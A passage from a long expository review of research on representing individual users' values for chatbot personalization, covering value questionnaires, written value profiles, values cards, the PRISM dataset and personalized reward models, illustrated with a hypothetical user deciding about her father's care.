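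The results are also weak evidence against the questionnaire itself. The models were small even for 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same ranking. Kumar and Jurgens machine-translated the dilemmas and checked the results by hand, but some errors seem to have remained. In one published example, a police officer can arrest his cousin or hold off and investigate further. The Chinese version of the second option omits the action and mentions only its risks. Translation errors can't fully explain the low scores, though, since the foundation profiles averaged only 59.3 in English.

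Another disadvantage of Hofstede's module is that it is meant for comparing societies. A dimension that separates countries well may not distinguish clearly between two people in the same country.

### Choosing a response to match target scores

Adams and colleagues start from a set of target scores and look for the response that fits them best. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, has four steps:

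1. The model receives the definition of one foundation, a new question with its possible responses, and five similar questions whose responses already have scores.
2. For each new response, it writes a sentence of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100 for how well the response demonstrates the foundation.
3. It repeats this for every foundation in the target.
4. A simple program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the response closest to the target.

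The distance in the last step is

d = √Σ(tₖ − sₖ)²

where tₖ is the target for foundation k and sₖ is the response's score. The method is "few-shot" because the prompt contains a few examples, which come from the dataset's annotators and not from the user. It is "comparative" because the model scores the responses side by side.

In Adams and colleagues' method, the model never chooses a response itself, so its own preferences have less influence. The method did about equally well with high and low targets. When they instead put the target in a prompt and had the model choose, it did poorly with targets that were low on every foundation.

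Adams and colleagues tested it on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of chatbot replies to questions from Reddit. Three crowd workers had each supplied a moral rule of thumb for every reply, such as "It's good to talk to your spouse about problems," and marked which foundations the rule involved and whether the reply agreed with it. For each foundation, Adams and colleagues counted +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 if the foundation didn't apply, then rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. If a reply agreed with two workers' rules about care and the third worker's rule didn't involve care, its care score is (2 + 3) / 6 = 0.83.

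The test used 336 questions and 60 target profiles. A choice was correct if the workers' scores for that reply were closest to the target. Random choices would be correct about half the time.

| Method | Llama 3B, moral foundations | Llama 70B, moral foundations | Llama 3B, response qualities | Llama 70B, response qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt | 55.1% | 54.8% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
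| Comparative regression | 58.1% | 58.9% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

Adams and colleagues also tested the method on a second dataset, where the targets were response qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The larger model was much better at matching these targets but hardly better at matching moral ones. One likely reason is noise in the moral scores, since a foundation counts only if one of three workers happened to think of a rule that involved it. The method is also slow, taking 131 seconds with the 3B model and one attempt per question, compared with 8 seconds for the prompt.

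Adams and colleagues generated the targets themselves, so their results don't show how well the method would serve a real user. Using questionnaire scores as targets would also be a problem, because low numbers mean different things on the two scales. A low authority score on the questionnaire means that a person gives authority little weight in moral judgments, while a low authority target in the method means that the response should defy authority. If a developer converted Maria's score of 1 out of 5 into a target of 0.2, the chatbot might urge her to ignore the doctors, even though she only thinks that their rank doesn't settle the matter.

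### Strength of expression under four systems

*VALUEFLOW* addresses disagreement between models about how strongly a text expresses a value, which is a problem for any such method. When several models rated the same texts from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support), their ratings differed even in sign 48% of the time. Having the models rank texts instead reduced this to 29%.

The researchers therefore had models compare up to 10,000 texts for each value, two at a time. They then estimated a strength θ for every text that best explained the comparisons:

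P(text i ranks above text j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

After converting these strengths to the scale from −10 to +10, they could score a new response by ranking it among texts with known scores. In tests with pairs of texts, people agreed with this order 85.3% of the time. Each value has its own scale, so a 5 for care is not necessarily as strong as a 5 for authority.

The researchers applied this to 32 values from four systems: 12 of Schwartz's values, six moral foundations (including liberty), seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross (such as gratitude), and seven kinds of rights. They then instructed ten models to answer as someone who valued or rejected each one, either strongly or slightly.

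Conformity and several of the moral foundations hardly moved in either direction. Models could express most rights more strongly when told to value them, but were hard to steer toward rejecting them. Many of Schwartz's values and Ross's duties moved both ways. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the easiest models to steer, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 the hardest. Sample texts that expressed a value shifted models less than instructions did.

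Results with five values at once are more relevant to a full profile. The value with the strongest positive target largely determined the response, and the model mostly expressed the values it was supposed to reject more weakly, rather than rejecting them. Apart from the highest score, most of a user's profile could therefore have little effect. That would be a loss if Poole and Jahanbakhsh are right that low priorities contribute much of a profile's benefit.

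*VALUEFLOW* also built profiles for 22 demographic groups from US opinion polls. The researchers used 5% of the data to estimate how strongly each answer expressed each value, then averaged these estimates, weighted by how often the group gave each answer. Models then predicted the group's most common answer to other questions, given either the profile or only the group's name. The profile raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4.

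The gains were uneven. For GLM-4, profiles raised accuracy on racial groups from 48.9% to 60.4% but slightly lowered it on groups defined by party or ideology, perhaps because a party's name already indicates much about how its supporters answer political polls. Unlike the names alone, the profiles also contained information from the group's real answers, so the gain may come more from the extra data than from describing it in terms of values. The main comparison doesn't separate the four systems, so it can't show whether moral foundations describe a group better than Schwartz's values do.

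Profiles like these describe groups, so every member of a group gets the same one. A chatbot that assigned Maria the average Republican profile would stereotype her as much as one that used the word "Republican", even though a list of value scores looks much more personal.

### Foundation scores as party labels

A profile made from Maria's own answers avoids that problem, but a model could still use it to guess her politics. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* summarizes past research as showing that progressives put care and especially equality first, while conservatives consider all six foundations in the revised questionnaire important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. A model trained on much text about American politics could easily treat a high authority score as equivalent to the label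 "Republican".

Such a guess would often be wrong. Suppose the correlation between authority scores and conservatism is 0.4, an invented figure, and that both follow a bell curve. Among people with above-average authority scores, the share who are also more conservative than average is

1/2 + arcsin(0.4) / π ≈ 63%

The other 37% are on the less conservative side. A model that placed them on the more conservative side would get their politics wrong, and might also predict that they hold typical conservative views on guns or taxes, which the questionnaire doesn't cover.

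Maria is a Republican, so the guess would be right in her case, but it could still do harm. Say she scores 4.2 on loyalty, 3.8 on purity and 1 on authority. Religious people also tend to score higher on purity, according to PsyPost, so her purity score may come from her faith and not her politics. A model might infer from her loyalty and purity scores that she is conservative, assume she values authority too, and advise her to defer to her priest or her father's doctor, despite her score of 1. Liu and colleagues found a similar failure when they gave models a political label together with an opinion that didn't fit it.

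UniMoral, Adams and colleagues' experiments and *VALUEFLOW* do not test whether models read foundation scores as party labels. Costa and colleagues studied the reverse inference, from a kind of person to a set of scores, by having 15 models complete the original questionnaire as 100 different characters. The standard deviation of a typical item's rating across characters was about 0.7 to 1.0 points, and some characters raised scores on several foundations together, such as authority and purity. Models evidently associate kinds of people with patterns of scores, but that doesn't prove they infer the kind of person from the pattern.

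Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in realistic tasks. For morality, the task was to give advice on everyday dilemmas. None of the tests reflected how the models behaved. A test of whether models treat foundation scores as party labels should therefore examine the models' advice or their predictions about real people, not their questionnaire answers.

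To run this test, researchers could collect people's foundation scores, party and opinions on a range of political issues, then have a model predict the probability of each opinion from the scores alone. A clearly positive explained-variation index for authority scores would mean that the model exaggerates how much those scores reveal about people's opinions. The most informative participants would be those whose scores are unusual for their party, such as Republicans who give authority little weight, because a model that relied on the party stereotype would make its largest errors about them.

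## Statements of values in ordinary language

A questionnaire records only what its designers thought to ask about. Maria can say in one sentence of ordinary language that she wants her father to go on running his own life, but her answers to Schwartz's questionnaire or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire can't show this.

Maria could write such a statement herself, an interviewer could help her find the words, or a model could infer her values from judgments she has already made. Writing it herself gives her the most control over what the model learns. Participants in PRISM wrote such statements, and users can already put one in a chatbot's custom instructions. But without help, people may write something too vague to use, such as "family comes first", which nearly everyone would agree with. In Kumar and Jurgens's experiment, small models given people's short self-descriptions predicted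 those people's moral choices hardly better than chance.

### Interviews and values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview that helps people describe their values without relying on slogans. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in making choices, except those that are merely instrumental. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend. She wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what she cherishes about the friendship.

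A values card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. The list makes vague words more precise. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be called honesty. One is about admitting the limits of the evidence, another is about preventing misunderstandings, and the third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

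The interview has four steps:

1. The participant picks a difficult request that someone might make to a chatbot, such as how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, and says what the chatbot should consider.
2. GPT-4 asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices. If she answers with a rule or slogan, it asks what good thing the rule is there to protect. If she is stuck, it asks about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it.
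3. The model checks that the criteria matter to her in themselves, then drafts a card.
4. She edits the card until she is satisfied with it.

Maria's card might be titled "Letting him decide". It could list what her father says he wants when nobody is pressing him, ways to make his house safer without taking over, and moments when she is really acting for her own peace of mind. A model could check a draft answer against each of these, which it couldn't do with "family comes first".

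In a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, sex and politics, 97% ended up with a card. The process took a median of 15 minutes and also included judging other people's values. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by it. Participants whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as the rest to say that the values they submitted expressed what they cared about.

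These results show that people recognize themselves in the cards, but not that a model could use a card to predict its owner's other judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues were collecting values to train one model for everybody and did not test individual prediction. They did check whether the cards applied beyond the request that had prompted them. Participants looked at a mixture of cards and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own scenario. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that scenario and 38.3% of those written for other scenarios. However, the software had picked the cards closest in theme to the participant's own, so those from other scenarios were already likely to fit.

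An interview can also lead people to endorse values they wouldn't have stated themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that when a statement of values is produced through a long conversation with a model, it is hard to distinguish what the user would have said unprompted from what she accepted. Values cards have the same problem because GPT-4 writes the first draft, and someone who approves a card after 15 minutes may be doing so mostly because it is well phrased.

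### Inferring a profile from ratings

Many users will never be interviewed, but a chatbot may have a record of which answers they liked. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can turn such a record into a written value profile, and measured how much useful information is lost. In their system, an encoder writes the profile and a decoder makes predictions from it.

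1. The researchers randomly divide each person's ratings into two sets, with at least two ratings in each.
2. The encoder, a language model, reads the first set and writes a description of the values that would explain those ratings.
3. The decoder, another language model, receives the description and a question from the second set. It gives a probability for each possible answer.
4. The researchers train the decoder on half of the people in the dataset, then test it on held-out judgments by the other half.

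The decoder was Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. For the encoder, the researchers compared two Gemma 2 models with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the encoder instructions but no training, partly to keep the profiles understandable. If they had trained the encoder and decoder together, a phrase such as "appreciates simplicity" could have come to stand for something quite different in the profiles.

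To compare descriptions, the researchers measured how much each one improved the decoder's predictions. The loss on one judgment is −ln p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the answer the person actually chose. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The test loss is the average over all held-out judgments, and

predictive information = test loss without a description − test loss with it

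The table shows an invented example. Its last column gives the typical probability for each loss, calculated as e^(−loss).

| What the decoder receives | Test loss | Predictive information | Typical probability given to the person's real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.95 | n/a | 38.7% |
| Demographic description | 0.93 | 0.02 | 39.5% |
| Written value profile | 0.88 | 0.07 | 41.5% |
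| Examples of past ratings | 0.85 | 0.10 | 42.7% |

The encoder wrote the profile from the same ratings that appear in the last row, and the profile kept 0.07 / 0.10, or 70%, of their predictive information. The last column shows that the ratings themselves improve predictions only slightly, so the profile's improvement is also small. Predictive information also depends on the decoder, because facts that it can't use don't reduce its loss.

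The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of description, and another that received no information about the person. This last decoder still learned which answers are common, so a description that only moves predictions toward common answers has no advantage over it. The demographic statements in Jiang and colleagues' experiment may have done only that.

### How profiles compare with labels and examples

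Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one survey) | Opinion questions, US | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinion questions, UK | 259 | 3,100 |

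The researchers draw firm conclusions only from the first four datasets, because the results for the two small ones were noisy. In one of these four, ValuePrism, each of the 4,500 "raters" is a single value, right or duty that the researchers treated as if it were a person with opinions. The firm evidence about real people therefore comes from the other three.

On all four large datasets, examples of past ratings improved predictions most. Profiles written by Gemini came next and kept over 70% of the examples' predictive information. The smaller encoders' profiles also helped on three datasets but not on DICES. Writing a useful profile seems to require a fairly capable model. Today's models are far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their profiles may well keep more of that information.

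Demographic descriptions generally added little, and the gains were not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics were more predictive than the profiles, mainly because they included political affiliation. The profiles were more predictive on the other four datasets with demographic data, but two of those datasets are small and noisy.

The evidence that profiles work better than demographics therefore comes mostly from ratings of hate speech and toxicity, which are quite different from Maria's question about her father. Many of the profiles for these ratings contain phrases such as "Profanity tolerance", which describes how someone reacts to swearing rather than a guiding principle in life. A profile inferred from a user's ratings may not always be a better guide to her values than her party or religion.

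Giving a model both profiles and demographics generally produced the best predictions, so each contained information that the other lacked. However, the study measured accuracy and not stereotyping. In Zhong and colleagues' small experiment, adding value statements to a demographic profile raised GPT-5.1's homogenization rate, so a developer who combines the two should check for both accuracy and stereotyping.

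PRISM is the dataset most like a chatbot's own records, but its results are too noisy to rank the descriptions with confidence. The researchers used only the opening turn of each conversation, which left an average of fewer than six choices per person. They had to split these between writing the profile and testing it, and two or three choices are too few to infer much about someone.

The decoders were also well calibrated, so when they gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. This bears on stereotyping because a model that must give a single answer has to predict that two people with the same profile will answer alike, while a calibrated decoder can give them the same probabilities and still allow for different answers.

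### Sorting people by their profiles

Sorensen and colleagues also asked whether a few shared profiles could replace thousands of individual ones. They searched 100 of the profiles for the sets of two, four or eight that predicted best when each person was given the profile in the set that best fit their past ratings.

On DICES and OpinionQA, two shared profiles kept 60% and 51% of the predictive information, respectively, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. On the hate speech data and ValuePrism, shared profiles helped but kept much less of this information, perhaps because people disagree there in more varied ways.

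The shared profiles also predicted better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Two profiles predicted toxicity ratings better than the rater's country did. Four did better than religiosity on hate speech and political ideology on OpinionQA. The comparison somewhat favors the profiles, because the researchers used each person's past ratings to choose a profile but not to assign a demographic group.

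For toxicity, the shared profiles mainly separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who react strongly to it, and when there were four profiles, they cut across every demographic group. On OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of people who called themselves conservative, and another mostly of people who called themselves liberal, although the encoder was never given those labels.

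A paragraph that seems specific to one person may describe little more than her type. If a model infers Maria's profile from her answers to a political survey, the profile could easily convey no more than the label "Republican". The model would need ratings related to her father's independence to learn about it.

### Reading and correcting a profile

The main argument for ordinary language is that the user can read it. She can understand a sentence such as "prefers to let relatives make their own decisions" without help, and can say if it is wrong. She would need an explanation of her questionnaire scores, and a user embedding is a list of numbers that means nothing to her.

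A written description of a user can also work with more than one model. An embedding usually works only with the model that produced it, so a user who changed chatbots would need a new embedding. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize people's tastes from their past choices of items such as books and news stories. The summaries improved several other models' predictions by 0.76% to 8.70%, depending on the model and task.

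Reading a profile is useful only if the model follows its ordinary meaning. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by choosing the two profiles that changed the decoder's predictions for a question the most, then asking Gemini to match each profile to its predictions. For the question of whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, one profile put the collective good above individual needs, and the other expressed a strong belief in individual liberty. With the liberty profile, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92%.

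Gemini matched the profiles correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and about 90% to 96% of the time on the other datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the decoder responds sensibly to the words. But the test used the pairs with the largest differences, which are the easiest to match, and no people took part. It also does not establish that a profile accurately describes the person. Sorensen and colleagues leave asking people how well their profiles represent them to future research.

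In *GRAVITY* (2025), GPT-4o used ten of a participant's reactions to statements about values to predict their reactions to others. Participants agreed with 84% of the predictions, but they saw each prediction before saying whether it was right, and people tend to agree with a plausible guess about themselves. A stricter test would have participants react to the statements before seeing the predictions.

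Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people in their twenties chat with a friendly bot over about a month. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. This method also inferred values from conversation, though it produced scores rather than a written profile. When participants were shown unlabelled charts of their own answers and the model's predictions, 15 preferred the chart of their own answers and five preferred the model's.

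The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. One likely reason is that it had only what people happened to mention. A participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model would base its impression of her on that, although "my job is just a certain part of my life". Similarly, if a churchgoer never mentions church to a chatbot, her profile could leave out her faith.

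Even so, 13 of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues caution that a persuasive explanation can convince people even when it is inaccurate. A user's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that infers the user's values can also generate a persuasive explanation for its inference.

One remedy is to show the evidence for each claim. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model rate the communication style of 20 office workers from their meetings and messages, and linked every rating to quotations. The links helped participants find mistakes. The model tended to rate people too highly on desirable traits, and without the quotations they might not have objected. *Value Faces* (2026) showed people values inferred from their messages in different relationships.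 Looking at the evidence sometimes helped them understand a surprising result and sometimes revealed an error or missing context.

But Shang and colleagues also found that participants revised their ratings of themselves after seeing the model's. They may have learned something true about themselves or just deferred to the model. Either way, a user's opinion of herself is no longer an independent check on her profile once she has read it.

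A profile that feels right to the user does not necessarily work well. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendations in which how representative users found their written profile correlated only weakly with how good the recommendations were. This might not hold for values, but users' approval of a profile and its accuracy need to be tested separately.

### What an edit changes

An edit can remove a false inference or add something the model could not have known. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a dislike that a film recommender wrongly inferred and adding an interest in horror movies. Maria might delete "follows family custom" and write that she kept her mother's ring out of loyalty.

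The system then has to act on the edit. If the encoder reads the same choices again next month, it could easily restore the sentence she deleted. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that prevents this by giving a user's explicit edits precedence over anything it inferred. It also measures whether adding an interest changes the recommendations, because an edit can be lost at several points between the profile and what the user sees. A chatbot would need a similar check, because letting users edit a profile that has little influence on the answers would only give them a false sense of control.

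Sorensen and colleagues compare editing a profile to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The user's ratings are the judgments, the inferred profile contains possible principles behind them, and the user decides which principles she endorses. The researchers also suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by groups they never chose to join.

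A user who edits a profile inferred from her ratings could make it worse at predicting her choices. Suppose the profile says that Maria is impatient with her brother, as her ratings suggest, and she replaces this with "I want to be fair to him". The new sentence may be worse at predicting which response she would pick when angry, though it is probably a better guide to the advice she would be glad to have followed. A test that counts only held-out judgments would then give the edited profile a lower score.

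### False inference and exposure

Several profiles can fit the same ratings equally well. Two of Maria's recorded choices favored asking her grandson what he wanted and leaving the decision about her knee to her. A model could explain both by saying that

- she believes people should make their own decisions,
- she distrusts experts and authority, or
- she likes responses that don't tell anyone what to do.

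All of these explanations fit the ratings, but they lead to different advice about the care home. The first would make her father's wishes central, the second might lead the chatbot to play down his doctor's warnings, and the third is a matter of style. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that when the ratings fit more than one explanation, the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. It then gives the decoder that explanation as a plain statement, without marking it as a guess. Giving the decoder the original examples at least leaves the alternatives open.

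Liu and colleagues found that a model told only to summarize someone's choices often wrote something too generic or fixed on one aspect of the person. They kept only summaries that let a model predict the person's later choices, then trained their own model to write summaries that raised the predicted probability of those choices. This should remove explanations that predict badly, but it can't remove false ones that happen to predict well. For example, "distrusts experts" might predict Maria's choices until she is asked about something on which she trusts her doctor completely, whereas asking her if the description is true would quickly settle the question.

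Some values may also be hard to put into words. Maria might recognize a tactless answer at once without being able to say what makes it tactless. Sorensen and colleagues expect profiles to work less well for people whose values ordinary language doesn't capture, and their profiles were all in English. Such values may account for part of the roughly 30% that profiles lose, though a better encoder might recover some of it.

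Privacy is the other serious objection. A written profile can reveal beliefs that the user never stated. On OpinionQA, the encoder was not given anyone's ideology, yet its profiles separated liberals from conservatives. Maria can read her profile, but so can anyone else who finds it. An employer or relative could learn her views on religion and family from it, whereas they would learn nothing from her user embedding.

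Participants in Yun and colleagues' study often wanted to see an accurate picture of themselves but show other people a more selective one. One said that the level of detail was "why I feel exposed". The researchers also warn of what they call weaponized empathy, in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles, for example through an interview, so that they can decide what to reveal. They also propose replacing individual profiles with shared ones. Shared profiles would reduce accuracy only slightly on toxicity and political opinions. They would hide a person's peculiarities but not necessarily her politics, since belonging to a group made up almost entirely of conservatives suggests that she is conservative too.

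### Preferences, reasons or norms

Even if Maria can write whatever she likes and the model will follow it, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what her statement should contain. It could record what she prefers, her reasons for preferring it, or the norms she accepts (shared rules and expectations about how people should behave). The choice matters when circumstances change, as in the table, where Maria's father surprises everyone by saying he would like to move into the care home because he wants company.

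| What the statement records | Maria's statement | What a model could infer after her father's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | "I'd rather Dad stayed in his own house." | She is against the move |
| A reason | "Dad should decide how he lives." | She supports the move |
| A norm | "In our family, you don't overrule a parent who can still think for himself." | She should accept the move, even if she dislikes it |

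*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against relying on preferences alone. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons, and without them a model is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new situations in ways she would endorse. The paper describes three stages of a decision. A person first evaluates the options by each value that matters, such as her father's independence, his safety and her own health. She then weighs those evaluations against each other for the situation, and finally decides.

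Sometimes a person cannot weigh two values against each other. Maria may be unable to say whether another year in his own house is worth a higher risk of a broken hip, even though she doesn't think the two are equal. A list of her choices would not show this, because she has to choose something in the end. If she writes in her statement that she is torn, a good assistant can help her think the decision through without pretending to know which option is better.

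Edelman and colleagues add that choices reflect values mixed with other influences, such as impulse, habit, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents' disapproval. They also think that describing norms as preferences misrepresents them as private tastes. An audience's applause, for example, is how people in that setting show appreciation, not just something each person happens to enjoy.

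A defender of preferences can reply that choices are at least observable. The evidence from Sorensen and colleagues also favors raw examples over a description of the values behind them, at least for prediction. And people often judge first and find reasons afterwards, as Haidt argues about morality, so Maria's stated reason may not be what moved her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds, however, that a reason can justify an action without having caused it. Which side is right for a chatbot depends largely on its task. It needs to know what drives Maria's choices if it is guessing which response she will click on, but it needs reasons she stands by if it is giving her advice that she could defend to her father and brother.

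Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of plain text as of preferences. A model told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't specify which. Free text can also include slogans such as "Family Values", which may be shorthand for a considered position or just a sign of political loyalty.

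They propose "thick" models of value, which put some structure on what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They describe four ways to do this:

- restricting values to a certain format or subject, as values cards do,
- requiring a link to real practices or to moral situations that people have faced,
- testing whether a value serves some basic function, such as remaining useful across many situations,
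- or accepting a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by showing how to balance honesty with tact.

The objection to slogans is convincing, and it applies to much of what users would type into a settings box. It is less clear whether structure would help a model serve an individual. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Sorensen and colleagues' profiles had no such structure and still kept most of the predictive information in the examples. Neither group has compared how well a values card and an ordinary paragraph predict the same person's held-out judgments.

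A structured process for collecting values may not be as neutral as its supporters hope. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of what such a process could exclude, because it is only a means to other ends. Schwartz's questionnaire treats control of resources as a value in its own right, and some people rank it first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that models already match people with self-enhancement values worst. If an interviewer kept asking such a user what the money was for, the user might discover a deeper value, or might just learn to give a more respectable answer.

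## Examples of a user's own preferences, and the PRISM dataset

Maria can prefer one chatbot response over another without putting a value into words or defending it to an interviewer. People already make such choices while using chatbots, so examples are easy to collect. Much of the research on learning from one person's choices uses the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

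### How Kirk and colleagues built PRISM

In November and December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey and then talked to chatbots. In the survey, they

- gave their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, country and other demographic details,
- described their values and guiding principles in their own words,
- wrote instructions for how a chatbot should behave,
- and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity in a chatbot's responses.

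PRISM therefore has a demographic description, a written statement and preference examples for the same person. It has no questionnaire profile, because the survey didn't include Schwartz's questionnaire or any similar inventory.

Each participant then had six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. They typed an opening message, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two responses at every later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings of 21 now-obsolete models. Kirk and colleagues told the models to limit responses to 50 words so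 that length would affect the ratings less.

Any two rated responses from the same turn can serve as a preference example, with the higher-rated one as the choice. The scores also show how strong the preference was, which a choice between two responses doesn't.

Kirk and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas for 33 other countries so that no region would dominate. The sample still skews White, Western and educated, and it includes only English speakers. The task took about 70 minutes on average, so PRISM can't show whether the preferences lasted, a question for a follow-up experiment two years later.

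### Groups, individuals and topics

Nearly everyone in PRISM wanted factual, fluent and helpful responses, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their values, rating it 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26.

After each conversation, participants rated how much qualities such as factuality had mattered in choosing a response. These ratings correlated only weakly with what they had said they wanted in the survey, though the design of the task may partly explain this.

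Demographic groups differed somewhat in what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether group membership predicted topic, controlling for conversation type. They found that 11% of the links between group and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But 84% of the clusters of very similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

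These differences in topic make it hard to compare groups' preferences. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens and GPT-4 doing badly on that subject. Men would then give GPT-4 lower ratings even if they agreed with women about every response.

To limit this problem, they compared models using only participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. The rankings still varied by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. But balancing the types of conversation doesn't balance the topics within them. Random samples of 100 people also gave very different rankings of the leading models, so some of the regional differences may be chance.

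Kirk and colleagues found that individuals differed even when they raised the same topic. In one such group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists. No model suited most people, either. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

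*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a newer dataset covering about 15,000 people in five countries. It has ten times as many participants as PRISM but far less geographic variety. Some participants made hundreds of choices, which is the dataset's main advantage for personalization and makes it better than PRISM for testing whether more examples from each person would help. PRISM is still better for comparing kinds of user description.

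### Three ways to use examples

The simplest way to use preference examples is to copy some of the user's past choices into the prompt, along with the responses she rejected. The model then has the original evidence, but has to infer what the choices have in common.

Another way is to have a model summarize the choices as text, as in the written value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, combine a summary with examples:

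1. A model guesses which of two responses the user preferred and explains why. The system discards the explanation if the guess was wrong.
2. From the remaining explanations, the model writes a persona, which is a short description of what the user seems to like.
3. The system tries out different sets of past choices and keeps the set that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user.

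The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples.

The remaining way is to fit a user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the user. This usually starts from a model of how people choose between two responses, A and B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, a score for how much someone likes a response. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either response. The probability of choosing A is 73% if A's reward is 1 higher than the other response's, and 88% if it is 2 higher. A reward model is a program trained on recorded choices to estimate r.

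Developers usually train one reward model for all users. Li, Zhou and colleagues show in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) that this amounts to majority voting. If 70% of users choose A over B, the fitted model gives A a higher reward for everyone, including the 30% who chose B.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user a different reward without training a separate model for each one. A user's reward is a weighted mix of K shared components:

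r_u(A) = w₁R₁(A) + w₂R₂(A) + … + w_K R_K(A)

The components R₁ to R_K are scoring functions learned from all users' choices together. Each user has their own weights w₁ to w_K, which can't be negative and add up to 1. For a new user, LoRe keeps the components fixed and estimates only the weights, which should take far fewer examples than learning a whole reward function. The components have no names, so researchers would have to examine the scores to find out what each one rewards, which might be detail or caution.

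Li and colleagues instead train the language model that writes the responses. In one version of their method, P-DPO, each user's embedding has a part common to everyone and a personal offset:

e_u = e₀ + o_u

The loss for one choice of A over B, when the model uses embedding e, is

L(e) = −log σ(β log[π_e(A) / π₀(A)] − β log[π_e(B) / π₀(B)])

where π_e is the probability that the model gives a response when using e, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The loss falls as training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. P-DPO's objective has a user-specific term, L(e_u), and a generic term, L(e₀). The user-specific term teaches the model what this user likes. The generic term teaches it to respond well when it doesn't know who the user is.

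A new user gets e₀, so the model treats her like every other new user unless she also supplies a written description, which the method can use.

### Three choices, three explanations

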